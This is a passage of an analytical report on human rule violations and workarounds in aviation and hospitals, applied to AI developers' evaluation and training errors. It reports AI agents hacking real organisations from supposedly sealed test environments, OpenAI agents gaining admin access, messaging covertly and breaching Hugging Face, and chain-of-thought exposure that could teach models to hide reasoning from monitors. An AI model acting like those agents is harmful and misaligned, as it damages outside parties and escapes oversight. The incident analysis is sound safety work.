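Neither Amazon nor GitLab reported that anyone had deliberately broken a rule. Violations are harder to study than slips because people who break rules have a reason to keep quiet, so incident reports and interviews probably miss many violations. Better evidence comes from flight recorders that nobody was monitoring at the time and from observers who did not tell staff exactly what they were looking for.

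### The crash at Bedford

On the evening of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet failed to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. The two pilots, a flight attendant and four passengers died. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the accident, explains how an experienced crew came to attempt a takeoff with the controls locked.

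A gust lock holds a parked aircraft's rudder and other control surfaces still so that the wind can't damage them. The crew should have released it before starting the engines, but they didn't. They also skipped a check that would have revealed the lock, which was to move each control as far as it would go in both directions after starting the engines. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no mention of a checklist in the roughly 11 minutes between the passengers boarding and the aircraft reaching the runway.

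The captain had about 11,250 hours of flying experience and the other pilot more than 18,500. Both had flown this aircraft for about seven years and had completed refresher training the previous September. The NTSB concluded that fatigue, alcohol, drugs and illness played no part.

Another recorder held data from the aircraft's last 176 takeoffs, over nine months, with the same two pilots on every flight. They checked all the controls before only two of those takeoffs, and some of the controls before another 16. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists at least a partial check before 8 of the first 14 takeoffs, so the crew made only 10 checks, full or partial, before the next 162.

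The habit was probably getting worse, although the recording doesn't go back far enough to show when it began. A freelance pilot who had flown with the captain two or three times, several years earlier, remembered him doing a complete check before every flight. The captain may have been more careful then, or more careful with a stranger beside him.

The NTSB calls the omission intentional and habitual. It couldn't ask the pilots, so it inferred this largely from how consistently they left out the check. The inference seems sound, because pilots who were only forgetful would have remembered the check more often than twice in 176 attempts. Even the interrupted students in the doughnut experiment usually remembered to clean the machine. But the NTSB accepts that nobody knows whether the pilots made a conscious choice on the night of the crash. They may have decided long before that the check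 was unnecessary and then stopped thinking about it.

Skipping the check did no harm on the earlier flights because the gust lock was off. This time the crew had also forgotten to release the lock, which was probably a lapse. Gulfstream had designed a mechanical stop to limit the throttles to about 6 degrees of movement while the lock was on, but it failed too. When investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved between 18 and 24 degrees, enough for the aircraft to gather speed. The regulator had approved the design from drawings, and nobody had tested whether the stop worked.

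When the captain tried to lift the nose and found the controls locked, the crew had about 11 seconds in which they could still have stopped on the paved surface. One of them apparently tried to free the lock by cutting hydraulic power to the controls, which works on a parked aircraft but not at 150 knots. The crew began braking after about 10 seconds but didn't reduce engine power for another four. The NTSB attributes the delay partly to surprise and partly to the attempt to free the lock, a knowledge-based mistake.

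### Why the company did not notice

The pilots' employer had rules against what they were doing. Its manual required them to complete every checklist, and the owners had warned them in a letter that they could lose their jobs for wilfully disregarding procedures. The company had passed safety audits in 2010 and 2012, but the second auditor didn't watch a flight because none was planned during the visit. One of the two men in the cockpit was the chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that pilots followed procedures.

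The aircraft had recorded every missed check, but the company had no programme for examining the data. The argument for trusting AI developers' staff relies partly on an employer's ability to log what they do and dismiss them. The Bedford crew were also recorded and could be dismissed. Logs are unlikely to deter a routine violation if nobody reads them, or if the person who reads them has the same habit.

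The NTSB suspects that small operators face a particular risk. At a large airline, pilots often fly with colleagues they have just met, so they need the standard procedures to work together. The Bedford pilots had flown together on every flight in 2014 up to the crash, and for about 85 per cent of the aircraft's flying hours in 2013. Their habits could change together without either finding it odd. Two engineers who always approve each other's changes would face much the same risk.

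### How many other crews skipped the check

The NTSB found no figures on how often other business pilots made the check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 379 aircraft of more than 30 types from 2013 to 2015.

| Takeoffs | No control fully checked | Some controls fully checked | All controls fully checked |
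|---|---|---|---|
| Bedford aircraft (176) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Business fleet (143,756) | 2% | 16% | 82% |

The Bedford crew were far from typical, but about 18 in every 100 flights in the wider fleet also took off without a complete check. Operators contributed the data without identifying details, so the data show how often checks were incomplete but not why. Some pilots who made partial checks may have carelessly stopped short of a control's limit. Others may have misunderstood what the manufacturer wanted, since the project team found that manufacturers describe the check in different ways. The 2 per cent of flights with no valid check at all are more likely to involve violations, though some of those crews may have forgotten.

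Only about 1 per cent of business operators had a programme for monitoring flight data. Operators who choose to monitor their pilots are probably more careful than average, so the rate among the rest could well be higher.

The crash, which killed seven people, seems to have modestly reduced the number of flights with no check at all, but hardly affected the overall rate of incomplete checks. Gulfstream wrote to all its operators twice that summer to stress the importance of the check. Across the fleet, the share of flights with no check averaged 2.8 per cent before the accident and about 1.5 per cent afterwards, but by December 2015 it had returned to its three-year average of 2 per cent. The overall rate of incomplete checks was 17.66 per cent up to the NTSB's final report and 17.58 per cent in the three months after it.

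NBAA blames complacency and a lack of discipline. Complacency may be part of the cause, but the data don't measure it. Larger operators have the problem too. The NTSB cites airline data showing that crews on unstable approaches tried to land anyway 97 per cent of the time, although most airlines' policies prohibited it.

### Barcode scanning in hospitals

As far as anyone knows, nothing prevented the Bedford pilots from making the check, but nurses who bypass a barcode scanner often face an obstacle to using it. The nurse is meant to scan the patient's wristband and the drug packet, and a computer warns her if they don't match the prescription.

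Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff at five American hospitals used barcode systems for administering medication between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and examined the computers' logs. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause.

Some nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes on the medicine cart, the doorframe or the scanner itself, or wore several on their sleeves. When a dose took four packets, others scanned one packet four times, so the computer couldn't detect whether another packet held a different strength. Nurses also carried drugs for several patients at once and turned off the alarm sounds. For high-risk drugs, a second nurse was supposed to confirm the drug, the dose and the patient, but sometimes did so without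 looking.

The causes were mostly mundane. Barcodes were torn, smudged or hidden under another label, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Scanner batteries failed and wireless connections dropped. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so a nurse who left the cart in the corridor and took the scanner to the bedside couldn't see a warning that she had the wrong patient. Other nurses didn't want to wake sleeping patients.

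Scanning a copied wristband weakens the safety check more than openly refusing to scan. If a nurse scans the copy on the cart while standing at the wrong bed, the computer confirms that the drug is right for the patient named on the copy. The log then shows a successful check, so a manager who reviews it will find nothing wrong.

The logs do show overrides, in which a nurse records giving a drug without a confirming scan. Nurses at four of the hospitals overrode the system for 10.3 per cent of the drugs they recorded over one month. This figure is a poor measure of how often nurses used workarounds. It leaves out the copied barcodes, and many of the overrides were probably justified, since the system allowed them and asked for a reason.

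### How often nurses worked around scanning

Dutch researchers later counted workarounds by direct observation, using a plan described in *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017). Three pharmacy students, who had trained for the job and passed an exam, followed nurses on drug rounds in four hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew the students were watching but thought they were there to monitor the distribution of medicines. To decide how many doses to observe, the researchers assumed that nurses would use a workaround for 8 per cent of them.

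*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports workarounds in 62.7 per cent of observed doses (3,633 of 5,793). That is almost eight times the figure that specialists in the subject had assumed for planning purposes, although such an assumption is not a serious forecast. Managers at an AI developer who have never counted workarounds may be no better at guessing.

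In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) put the share of doses with workarounds slightly higher, at 66 per cent. They estimate that the odds of a drug error were about three times as high when nurses used a workaround as when they didn't. If 10 per cent of doses without a workaround involved an error, for instance, odds three times as high would mean errors in about 25 per cent of doses with one, not 30 per cent.

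The researchers adjusted for other factors, but they couldn't rule out the possibility that hurried rounds caused both the workarounds and the errors. There is some reason to suspect this, because 78 per cent of the errors were omissions, in which a patient didn't get a prescribed drug at all. Skipping a scan could clearly lead a nurse to give the wrong drug, but it is less clear how it would lead her to give none.

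van der Veen and colleagues also looked for conditions that went with workarounds. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means that nurses used them more often than in the comparison group.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds ratio for a workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more patients per nurse | Five or fewer | 5.61 |
| Round between 6 and 10 p.m. | Round between 6 and 10 a.m. | 3.60 |
| Round between 2 and 6 p.m. | Round between 6 and 10 a.m. | 1.60 |
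| Monday | Sunday | 2.59 |
| Saturday | Sunday | 2.24 |
| Wednesday | Sunday | 1.92 |
| Drug not taken by mouth | Drug taken by mouth | 1.28 |

The number of patients per nurse had the largest effect, though the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 11. Nurses averaged four or five patients in two of the hospitals and six or seven in the other two, so other differences between the hospitals, such as their software, may account for some of this effect. The results for days of the week show no obvious pattern, and some could be due to chance.

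A nurse's experience made no significant difference. The comparison was crude, because it only split nurses into those with up to two years' experience and those with more, and the newer group included only 36 registered nurses. Still, the result agrees with the Sydney study, and neither supports the idea that experienced staff can be trusted to follow the rules because they understand the reasons for them.

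### What people say about their reasons

Researchers can use surveys to ask people why they skipped a step, which a recorder can't show. Reason and colleagues published a questionnaire for drivers in 1990 that separated violations from errors, and Lawton asked railway shunters in 1998 why they broke rules. Such surveys work only if people admit to what they do and know why they do it. A shunter who couldn't be bothered to follow a rule might say he was short of time because that sounds better.

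Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies, most of which combined several methods, such as interviews and observation. The causes they found included equipment and workload, but nurses also used workarounds because their colleagues did, to appear competent, and out of loyalty to the people they worked with. The researchers aimed to map the research and did not grade the quality of the studies, so the review can't show how much each cause matters.

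If these social reasons matter, experience could make routine violations more likely. A new nurse may know only the official procedure, whereas an established one also knows how people on the ward work and that scanning everything will make her look slow. Engineers at an AI developer could similarly learn which approval requests their colleagues expect them to read and which to approve without reading. A newcomer who asks a respected colleague to explain a routine change might worry about seeming ignorant or distrustful.

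### How a shortcut becomes normal

Drawing on earlier research, the NTSB suggests how the Bedford crew's habit may have developed. Pilots who repeat a check for years without finding a fault come to think it less important. They start to skip it and put the effort into something that seems more useful. Through this process, which safety researchers call procedural drift, the group eventually comes to see a departure from the written procedure as normal.

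The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, called a similar process the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the group comes to regard the departure as acceptable. René Amalberti, a French safety researcher, describes a migration towards unsafe practice, in which people under pressure gradually move away from the rules because each step makes the job faster or easier. In both accounts, people can end up far from the procedure without ever deciding to take a large risk.

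Experience doesn't correct routine violations because each person so rarely sees them do harm. Suppose a shortcut does harm once in 50,000 uses, and an engineer takes it five times a day. Over 230 working days a year she uses it 1,150 times, so it harms her work about once in 43 years. If 1,000 staff do the same, it does harm about 23 times a year.

She has about a 40 per cent chance of working for 40 years without ever seeing the shortcut do harm. A colleague who tells her that it is dangerous is contradicting everything she has seen. But her record is much weaker evidence than it feels, because a year of safe use rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only risks higher than about 1 in 380, more than 100 times the true risk.

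The benefits are far easier to notice. If the shortcut saves two minutes each time, she gains about 38 hours a year. Across the company, it saves about 38,000 hours and leads to 23 harmful events, or about one for every 1,700 hours saved. If each event takes up one person's afternoon, the time saved is worth it and the company should probably change the rule. But the shortcut is far too dangerous if any of those events could let an agent reach the internet from a test environment.

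Only the company can make this comparison, and even the company may not have the information. A team of ten would see harm about once in four years and could easily blame it on bad luck or the person involved. To find the pattern, someone has to collect the cases from all the teams and check whether the person in each case had taken the shortcut.

The calculation also assumes a constant risk. Many shortcuts are dangerous only when something else has already gone wrong, as skipping the control check was at Bedford. Introducing a more capable model could suddenly make that other failure much more likely. If the risk rose tenfold, there would be about 230 harmful events a year instead of 23, yet a typical engineer would still go more than four years between them, and her confidence would come almost entirely from working with the old model.

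### When a workaround is the better choice

Following the procedure isn't always the best choice. Debono and colleagues found studies in which workarounds were crucial to providing care. For example, a nurse can't scan a wristband that her patient has chewed through. If she follows the rule and withholds his medicine until someone prints a new one, he may go without a drug he needs.

Some rules also don't cover ordinary situations. The Dutch researchers compared the scanning instructions at their four hospitals. One hospital's instructions didn't cover patients without a barcode, another's didn't cover sleeping patients, and two hospitals' didn't cover how to record half a tablet. Nurses in those situations have to improvise, and it would be unfair to call that a violation.

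The hospitals had different rules about what was improper. Koppel and colleagues list recording a drug as given before the patient has taken it as a workaround, because the patient may never take it. But at one of the Dutch hospitals, the official procedure for a sleeping patient was to leave the drug at the bedside, record it as given and check at two in the morning. Van der Veen and colleagues also mention hospitals where staff routinely attached short-stay surgical patients' wristbands to the medicine cart, while American nurses who did much the same thing were breaking the rules.

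The threefold odds of a drug error come from comparing doses given with a workaround to doses given without one. The nurse with the chewed wristband is choosing between a workaround and a late or missed dose, so the figure alone can't be used to judge whether her workaround is justified. Her decision depends on which option is more dangerous for this patient. Debono and colleagues found few studies that measured the effects of workarounds, so she has little evidence to guide her.

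Even a sensible workaround can hide the problem that made it necessary. If nurses quietly copy every damaged wristband, the people who buy wristbands have no reason to look for stronger ones. An engineer who borrows a colleague's permissions because her own request takes three days may meet her deadline, but her managers won't learn that the approval system is too slow. Workarounds are also much harder to defend when the rule was easy to follow, as it was for the Bedford pilots, who had the time, equipment and training to make the check they skipped.

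### Which violations are predictable

Evidence from hospitals and aviation suggests that violations are likely where equipment often fails, staff have too much to do, instructions leave out common cases, or a check hardly ever finds anything. They are likely to last where the same few people always work together and managers inspect documents instead of watching the work. An AI developer could use this list to choose which procedures to examine first. Obvious candidates would be approvals that almost never lead to a change and permissions that take days to obtain.

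These expectations are reasonable but untested. Van der Veen and colleagues found their risk factors by searching one set of observations, and describe them only as potential risk factors. A proper test would be to use the factors to predict which wards in other hospitals have the most workarounds, and then send observers to count them. The factors may not have the same strength among engineers, whose work leaves a different kind of record and who rarely have a patient waiting.

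Measuring a group's behaviour can make it very easy to predict more of the same. After the fourteenth takeoff on the Bedford recorder, anyone who forecast before each later flight that the crew would not make a complete check would have been right 162 times in a row. But no one could have predicted from those records that the crew would forget the gust lock on the last flight.

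## AI developers' reports of errors in setting up training and evaluations

Most public evidence about errors by AI developers' staff comes from accounts that their employers publish after finding a fault. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described two such faults. Evaluations that its staff believed to be offline had a live internet connection, and the software that scores models during training could read their chains of thought, which Anthropic tries to keep out of the scoring. Neither fault stopped anything from running, and both went unnoticed for a long time.

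### The open internet connection

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for several AI developers, built the evaluations. In each one, Claude got a fictional scenario and had to break into a machine on a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic runs such exercises before it releases a model and switches off the safeguards for them, as is usual in these tests.

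According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt (the written instructions at the start of a run) described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a connection was open. In a handful of runs, Claude used it to break into the systems of real organisations with basic, well-known methods.

Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, found suspicious runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations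 it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the three incidents involved six of them. In August, while gathering transcripts (the full records of runs) for an outside investigation, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. It included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) therefore counts four incidents in seven runs. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. The fourth incident means that Irregular's evaluations had an open internet connection in January, but nobody at either company realised this until July.

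### A mistake that two companies shared

Anthropic attributes the internet connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but also calls it a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, which could result from a slip or a lapse, such as forgetting to close a connection after building the environment, while a misunderstanding is a wrong belief about the setting. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as unintentional, but adds that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. Neither company explains how the connection came to be open. An engineer may have carried over a setting that was right for another test, or assumed that Anthropic wanted the connection.

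The staff's later actions are easier to classify. They told the model that it had no internet access and ran the evaluations without the usual safeguards, as they had intended. Their plan was safe only if the environment was sealed, so their error was a mistake in Reason's sense, even if the connection itself began with a slip.

The GitLab engineer noticed his slip within moments because the result was unexpected. Anthropic's staff had no such warning because the runs started, finished and produced scores as usual. The repetition also suggests a mistake rather than a slip. One person might accidentally leave a connection open once, but staff at two companies ran evaluations for months on the same false belief.

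The belief that the environment was sealed was also a common-cause failure, because it weakened several protections at once. In a sealed environment, it was reasonable to remove the model's safeguards, to state in the prompt that there was no internet instead of forbidding the model to use it, and to review only a sample of outside evaluations afterwards instead of watching them all live. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Once that layer failed, the others were missing or too weak to compensate.

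Involving a second company may have weakened the checking rather than strengthened it, because Anthropic could assume that Irregular knew its own environment, and Irregular could assume that Anthropic would object if anything looked wrong. Anthropic says that either company could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that testing every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

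In the prompt, the staff also passed on to the model their false belief that it had no internet access. A model told this can more easily mistake a real website for part of the exercise. An instruction not to use the internet would have applied whether or not the connection was open.

Other developers had the same problem. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than independent model failures. Even a developer with perfectly vetted and trained staff could have depended on a setting at another firm.

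### Smaller errors in the same evaluations

The open connection made the intrusions possible, and other features of the setup made them more likely. The classifications in the table are inferences from the companies' accounts, which don't use Reason's terms.

| Step | What the companies report | Probable type |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the environment | Internet access was open unintentionally | Slip, lapse or mistake |
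| Running evaluations in it | Both companies believed there was no access | Mistake |
| Naming the fictional target | The name matched a real web domain that an initial check had missed | Rule-based mistake ("no match found, so the name is free") |
| Writing the prompt | It set no limits on where the model could look | Mistake |
| Setting the target machine's lifetime | The machine shut down after 24 hours, before the model had finished | Lapse or mistake |
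| Providing a command for giving up | The command did not work | Slip, lapse or mistake |
| Deciding how to monitor outside evaluations | Mostly automated reviews of a sample, after the runs | Latent condition |

The 24-hour limit mattered because the runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In one, the target machine disappeared partway through and the model began looking for it elsewhere, eventually on the public internet. Anthropic later replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task if the environment had broken, and in every replay it did so within four turns of finding the target gone. Whoever chose 24 hours may have been following a rule that worked well for models that finished sooner, though neither company says so.

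In the January incident, Claude did have a command for giving up. After accidentally making its target unreachable, it tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic's software was misconfigured. Claude tried seven more times before the run ended. Irregular's environment was open to the internet, but Anthropic's staff were responsible for the faulty command.

Irregular attributes the choice of name to "human oversight" and says that it usually checks whether a fictional name belongs to a real company or website. The instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target, and the models kept to those addresses in the vast majority of runs. Irregular also says that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete at least thousands of simulations. That deadline is a plausible latent condition because it leaves little time to test each environment, but the company doesn't say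 that haste caused this error.

Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of the incidents it reported in July. Irregular may be referring only to the scenario with the unlucky name. If Anthropic is right, several scenarios shared a weakness, and fixing the name would have removed only one way of encountering it.

Neither account mentions a violation, but one could still have occurred, because a company might not mention a skipped check or might not know about it.

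### Chains of thought exposed to scoring

The other fault affected training. If the scoring software can read a model's chain of thought, it may give a lower score when the reasoning looks bad. Training can then teach the model to leave out the reasoning that monitors look for while still acting the same way.

Anthropic tries to avoid training against its models' chain of thought (CoT), but Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several failures. Redwood, an AI safety research group, draws on Anthropic's own reports. A technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8 per cent of the training episodes (scored attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Before that, a separate fault had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01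 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training.

Redwood also mentions an older model, Opus 4. Anthropic seems not to have decided whether to keep that model's reasoning out of the scoring, so an engineer who exposed the reasoning to the scoring may have broken no rule and carried out her plan correctly. The failure was in the instructions, which makes it a latent condition.

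The later cases are harder to classify, because an engineer could have slipped and sent the scorer the whole transcript, forgotten to remove the reasoning, or copied settings from an environment built before anyone cared about the problem. Anthropic traced the leak to several misconfigurations and says that messy code had accumulated. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its staff could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for various faults. Human reviewers had also dismissed some earlier automated warnings as false alarms.

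Webull, a financial site, reports that Anthropic later estimated that the exposure also affected at least 2.7 per cent of episodes for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi lists the exposure in *Anthropic Risk Report* among several training lapses that the company disclosed in August. It is unclear how much of this training took place after the April freeze.

### How easily Anthropic could have found the fault

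Redwood Research mainly criticizes the repetition, arguing that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first technical fault in Opus 4.6 so that the same kind of exposure could not happen again. It estimates that one person could have noticed the larger fault in a few hours, and that a reasonably reliable check on new environments would have taken a couple of weeks.

One of its suggestions is to read the exact input to the scoring software for 100 random episodes. If 8 per cent of episodes were faulty, the chance that none of the 100 would be faulty is about 1 in 4,000. The earlier fault affected only 0.01 per cent of episodes, so a sample of 100 would reveal it about 1 time in 100, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it would require reading about 30,000. To detect faults that affect few episodes, software could alter the chain of thought in many episodes and test whether the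 score changes.

These estimates benefit from hindsight. Redwood knew which fault to look for, whereas Anthropic's environments had many kinds of fault, and spending a few weeks on each would have been a lot of work. Hindsight is a weaker objection here than usual, because Anthropic already knew from the earlier exposure that this fault could occur. An inspector would still have needed to know that the scorer was not supposed to see the reasoning, and Redwood suspects that Anthropic may not have made this clear.

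Redwood also offers what it calls wild speculation about how the fault arose. It suggests that many groups were building training environments in parallel, that each could make the error independently, and that nobody was directly responsible for making sure that none did. Similarly, no one at GitLab was in charge of checking its backups. Anthropic's description of an overloaded review system is consistent with Redwood's guess but doesn't confirm it.

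Redwood notes that Anthropic didn't rely much on chains of thought when arguing that its models were safe. Redwood therefore doesn't treat these errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and thinks the company may take more care over the measures it does rely on.

### OpenAI's similar error and its consequences

When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for "seemingly" keeping its models' reasoning away from the scoring. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of error as Anthropic. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the disclosure ("RL" is reinforcement learning). OpenAI had built an automatic system to detect this error, ran it on past training and found that some of its graders, the models that score other models' work, had been able to read the reasoning. For one model, GPT-5.4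 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts.

OpenAI investigated whether the error had made its models' reasoning less informative, and concluded that it probably had no substantial effect. Access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores. A standard measure of how much an observer can learn from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that measure unaffected, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately exposed models' reasoning to scoring, and the properties of the reasoning that it examined did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model had.

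Redwood mostly agrees. It says the evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. It estimates that there is about a 3 per cent chance that the training taught the models not to mention worrying goals. OpenAI's tests could miss such a change if it affected only rare statements, because the graders' average scores and the general measure would hardly change.

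Redwood supposes, as an example, that a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts and gets a lower score each time. Redwood calculates this as 1.5 in 10,000 of all attempts, but 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 per cent affected is 1.5 in 100,000. It argues that there is so much training in total that even its original figure could amount to more than was used in almost any published experiment on the question. The corrected share is ten times smaller, and outsiders can't tell whether the argument still holds, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret.

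The exposure may also have affected the reasoning less than other influences did. Developers train models partly on the outputs of earlier models, which can pass on the earlier models' habits, and scoring a model's answers can also change how it reasons. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood's earlier post, thinks that Anthropic's training probably makes its models reveal less of their reasoning, but that the accidental exposure is not the main cause.

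### Whether people or models caused the intrusions

The harm from the open connection is much clearer, but Anthropic has changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs an evaluation). Anthropic reasoned that the prompt had misinformed the models, which then did what the exercise asked. On 31 August it listed two failures in the models' behaviour alongside the failure of operational security. On 9 September it withdrew part of the July account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

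The September assessment relies heavily on replays, in which researchers restart a run partway through and change the evidence. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, whose written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. Other copies of the model, when shown each piece of evidence from the run separately, classed 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly classed the evidence that way for about 1 per cent of its actions.

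When signs of a real system were added at one decisive point, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. The share of replays in which it went ahead stayed at around 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route. Anthropic calls the behaviour a combination of biased reasoning and recklessness.

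Another model, Opus 4.7, wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, adding a notice that the company did not permit access cut the share of attempts to interact with the target from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. These results support the view that clearer instructions would have helped. With Mythos 5, however, a reminder of which systems were allowed stopped the model in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The model's original run had nearly 1,900 actions, so a sentence in the opening prompt might not have been enough.

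These experiments are limited because the replays began in the middle of runs that had already gone wrong, and Anthropic used other AI models to classify most of the results. The researchers also simulated the responses to the models' actions, and say that flaws in the simulation may have changed how the models behaved.

A separate incident gives some evidence of how the models behave without the false belief about the connection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions against a real software project. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes reviews that the institute and Anthropic published on 23 October. In the institute's replays, Mythos 5 often continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no part in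 the test. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the run, it began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

The evidence therefore supports both explanations. Anthropic still believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline. A model that stopped at the first sign of a real company would also have done much less damage. In Reason's terms, each failure was necessary for the harm but not sufficient. Irregular, by contrast, says the incident with the unlucky name reveals nothing notable about any particular model, since most leading models would have found that target easy to exploit. Most may have the skill, but the replays show that models differ considerably in whether they go ahead.

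Even when a model is blamed for an error, staff are part of the explanation, because they decide how to train it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't properly complete a task, and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

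Anthropic now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake, made with imperfect information, and that it probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The mistake was knowledge-based, since the staff had little evidence about what the exercises did. In a later experiment, a version with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and nobody can tell whether the other version would have stopped.

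### Limits of self-reported cases

These figures don't measure how often staff make errors. The 141,006 runs are those in which a model could have reached the internet. One wrong setting can affect thousands of runs, and the accounts don't include the number of environments people set up or the number they set up correctly. Irregular gives a rate of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, but that rate also depends on what the models did. The 8 per cent of exposed episodes could have come from a few errors in heavily used environments.

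Anthropic's finding that more than 10 per cent of its training environments needed attention is the closest thing to an error rate, because each environment is a piece of work that somebody built. But the figure combines wrong settings with impossible tasks and scoring that a model could cheat, and it depends on how strictly the reviewers judged. It also doesn't show how many decisions went into each environment. If building one took 50 independent decisions, a fault rate of 10 per cent would mean about one error in 475 decisions.

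Companies can report only the errors they find. Anthropic found the intrusions because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and OpenAI found its exposed reasoning because it had built a detector. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and might have looked more careful than either company. The Record notes that Irregular's post doesn't include the total number of incidents.

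Anthropic and Irregular also don't say who opened the connection, what instructions that person had, or whether a colleague asked about it. Anthropic says it follows a blameless approach to investigating incidents. This may encourage staff to speak openly inside the company, but the public accounts leave out their explanations, so outsiders can only guess whether the error was a slip or a mistake.

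METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, may be able to find out more. In September Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic says METR will have access to its transcripts and employees, and that the employees may share confidential information. It does not mention access to the staff of Irregular, who built the environment.

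## AI developers' reports of dismissed warnings and bypassed reviews

Staff at Anthropic and Irregular didn't know about their open connection until Anthropic searched for such cases. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, came across warning signs at least three times in the six and a half weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but none of these stopped the work for more than a few days.

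### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

According to a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on a shared internal service around 26 May, and agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whom it told, or whether anyone considered stopping the training runs.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skills, and found that its agents were using the same service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the responders knew this.

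The agents' heavy use crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found evidence of its own involvement only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

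### Mistake, missing information or reasonable judgement

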